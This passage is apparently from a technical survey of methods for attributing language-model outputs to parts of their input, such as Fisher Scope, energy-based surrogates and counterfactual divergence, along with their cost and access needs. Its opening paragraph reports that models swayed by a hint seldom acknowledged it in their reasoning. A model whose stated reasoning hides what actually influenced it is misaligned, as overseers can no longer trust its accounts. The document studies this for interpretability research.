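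Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, use this comparison to study hidden influences on a model's reasoning. They gave two models descriptions of moral conflicts, with and without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 72.3% to 62.5% and that of Gemma-4-E4B-it from 76.2% to 72.6%. Yet in a manual check of 500 responses from each model, only 113 from DeepSeek and 4 from Gemma openly acknowledged the suggestion.

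Reading the responses therefore shows little of the suggestion's influence. Im and colleagues instead fixed a response, ran it after both prompts, and calculated the divergence at each position. To keep this manageable, they used only the most likely tokens under either prompt and the token actually in the response. They then traced the differences to activity inside the network. They did not score the words of the prompt, but an attribution method could do so using the same divergence.

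Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, score the words of the prompt. Their method, Fisher Scope, measures how sensitive the next-token distribution is to a small change in each input token's vector. It uses the curvature of the divergence between the original and changed distributions. The gradient of this divergence would not work because it is always zero when nothing has changed, where the divergence is at its minimum.

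Just before a model predicts a token, it holds a vector h, which a matrix W turns into one logit per vocabulary token. If p is the resulting list of probabilities, the matrix

`F = Wᵀ ( diag(p) − p pᵀ ) W`

describes how strongly a small change in h, in any direction, changes the distribution. Let u be the direction with the strongest effect, and let J_t be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to input token t. The influence of token t is then

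`influence of t = ‖ uᵀ J_t ‖`

One backward pass through the network computes this number for all input tokens at once. In one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds. Using up to 256 directions instead of one improved the results only slightly.

Liu and colleagues tested six models with up to 4 billion parameters on predicting the last word of a passage and on translating German into English. They blanked out the highest-scoring input tokens and measured the fall in the log probability of the correct next token. Fisher Scope and a related method, which measures how sharply peaked the distribution is, significantly beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. The margins were often small. For the smallest Llama model on last-word prediction, the average fall was 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.28 for the best established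 method and 0.26 for random tokens.

The result is still surprising, because the test concerns one particular token and Fisher Scope is not given that token. Liu and colleagues infer that the inputs that most affect the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. If so, explaining a likely token and explaining the distribution should often rank the inputs similarly. This gives little support to LERG, whose reference replies can have probabilities of one in many billions.

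Fisher Scope explains only one position at a time, and its scores are unsigned. It also measures the effect of tiny changes to a token's vector, which may not predict the effect of deleting the word.

### Training a second model to predict the scores

Most of these measures require many runs for each message. Rezaee and colleagues reduce this in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* by training a small surrogate model on 20,000 prompts and the target model's responses to them. The surrogate learns to give a low number, called the energy, to prompts and responses that belong together, and a high one to mismatched pairs. A second network then learns to choose the prompt sentences that matter for a given response sentence, by minimising

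`E(chosen sentences, response sentence) − E(other sentences, response sentence) + λ × (number of sentences chosen)`

Because the surrogate represents sentences by their embeddings, it should treat "I am delighted to come" and "I am happy to come" almost alike. However, it learns which sentences go together, so it may credit a sentence that fits the response but didn't influence it. It also can't rank the words "kindly" and "free", because the invitation is a single sentence.

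The biography test measures how well the selected facts preserve the meaning of the original sentence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the surrogate scored 0.108, below both likelihood-based LIME (0.149) and text-only LIME (0.131). For Gemma-2-9B, the surrogate scored 0.228, below text-only LIME (0.250). It did beat a program that looks for facts with similar wording (0.060 for Llama and 0.180 for Gemma), so it had learned more than word overlap.

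When the researchers measured success by the log probability of the original sentence, the word-overlap program came first by a wide margin, even though it never uses the model it is supposed to explain. For Llama, it scored 0.725, against 0.421 for the text-only LIME and 0.124 for the surrogate. A program can therefore do well on a test that re-scores a sentence's exact wording by finding the facts that the sentence copies.

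In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict in words whether removing part of the input would change the target model's answer, and what the new answer would be. They found that a model learns to predict these changes in its own answers better than other models do. Such a prediction shows the direction of a change, which a divergence doesn't. But it assumes that there is one new answer to predict, and the dinner invitation has several possible answers.

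### Cost and access

The table gives the approximate work for a 20-word message if a program deletes one word at a time and samples 100 replies where needed. The scores come from the dinner invitation.

| Measure | "kindly" | "free" | Work | What the model must provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty change of A | 1.39 | 0 | 21 scorings | Probabilities for supplied text |
| A against C | 1.39 | 0.53 | 42 scorings | Probabilities for supplied text |
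| Comparing greedy replies | Reply changes | No change | 21 generated replies, 20 comparisons | Text |
| Divergence over replies | 0.16 | 0.60 | 100 generated replies, 2,000 scorings | Probabilities for supplied text |
| Divergence over meanings | 0 | 0.20 | 2,100 generated replies, sorted by meaning | Text |
| Next-token divergence along A | 0.17 | 0.67 | 21 scorings | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |

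Deleting several words at a time multiplies the work. With LERG's 1,000 perturbed inputs, the divergence over meanings would take about 100,000 generated replies. MExGen limits its LIME variant to about ten perturbed inputs for each unit of text. It reduces the number further by scoring whole sentences first and splitting only the important ones into phrases or words. In Rezaee and colleagues' comparison, LIME needed 1,000 queries to the target model for each prompt. Their surrogate needed 20,000 queries for training and none afterwards, so it needs fewer queries in total beyond 20 prompts. But each new target model or task needs its own surrogate, which took about 30 hours to train on two graphics cards.

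Access to the model can matter more than how much work a measure takes. With an open-weight model, an analyst can use every measure in the table. If a service returns only text, the analyst can compare generated replies but can't calculate even the certainty change, which takes the least work.

A service that returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens may not be enough either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain that such a list is insufficient even for the model's own output, because deleting part of the input can make the original tokens very improbable. If a deletion lowers a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.0002, the token may drop off the list, and the program then has no value for the token whose probability changed most.
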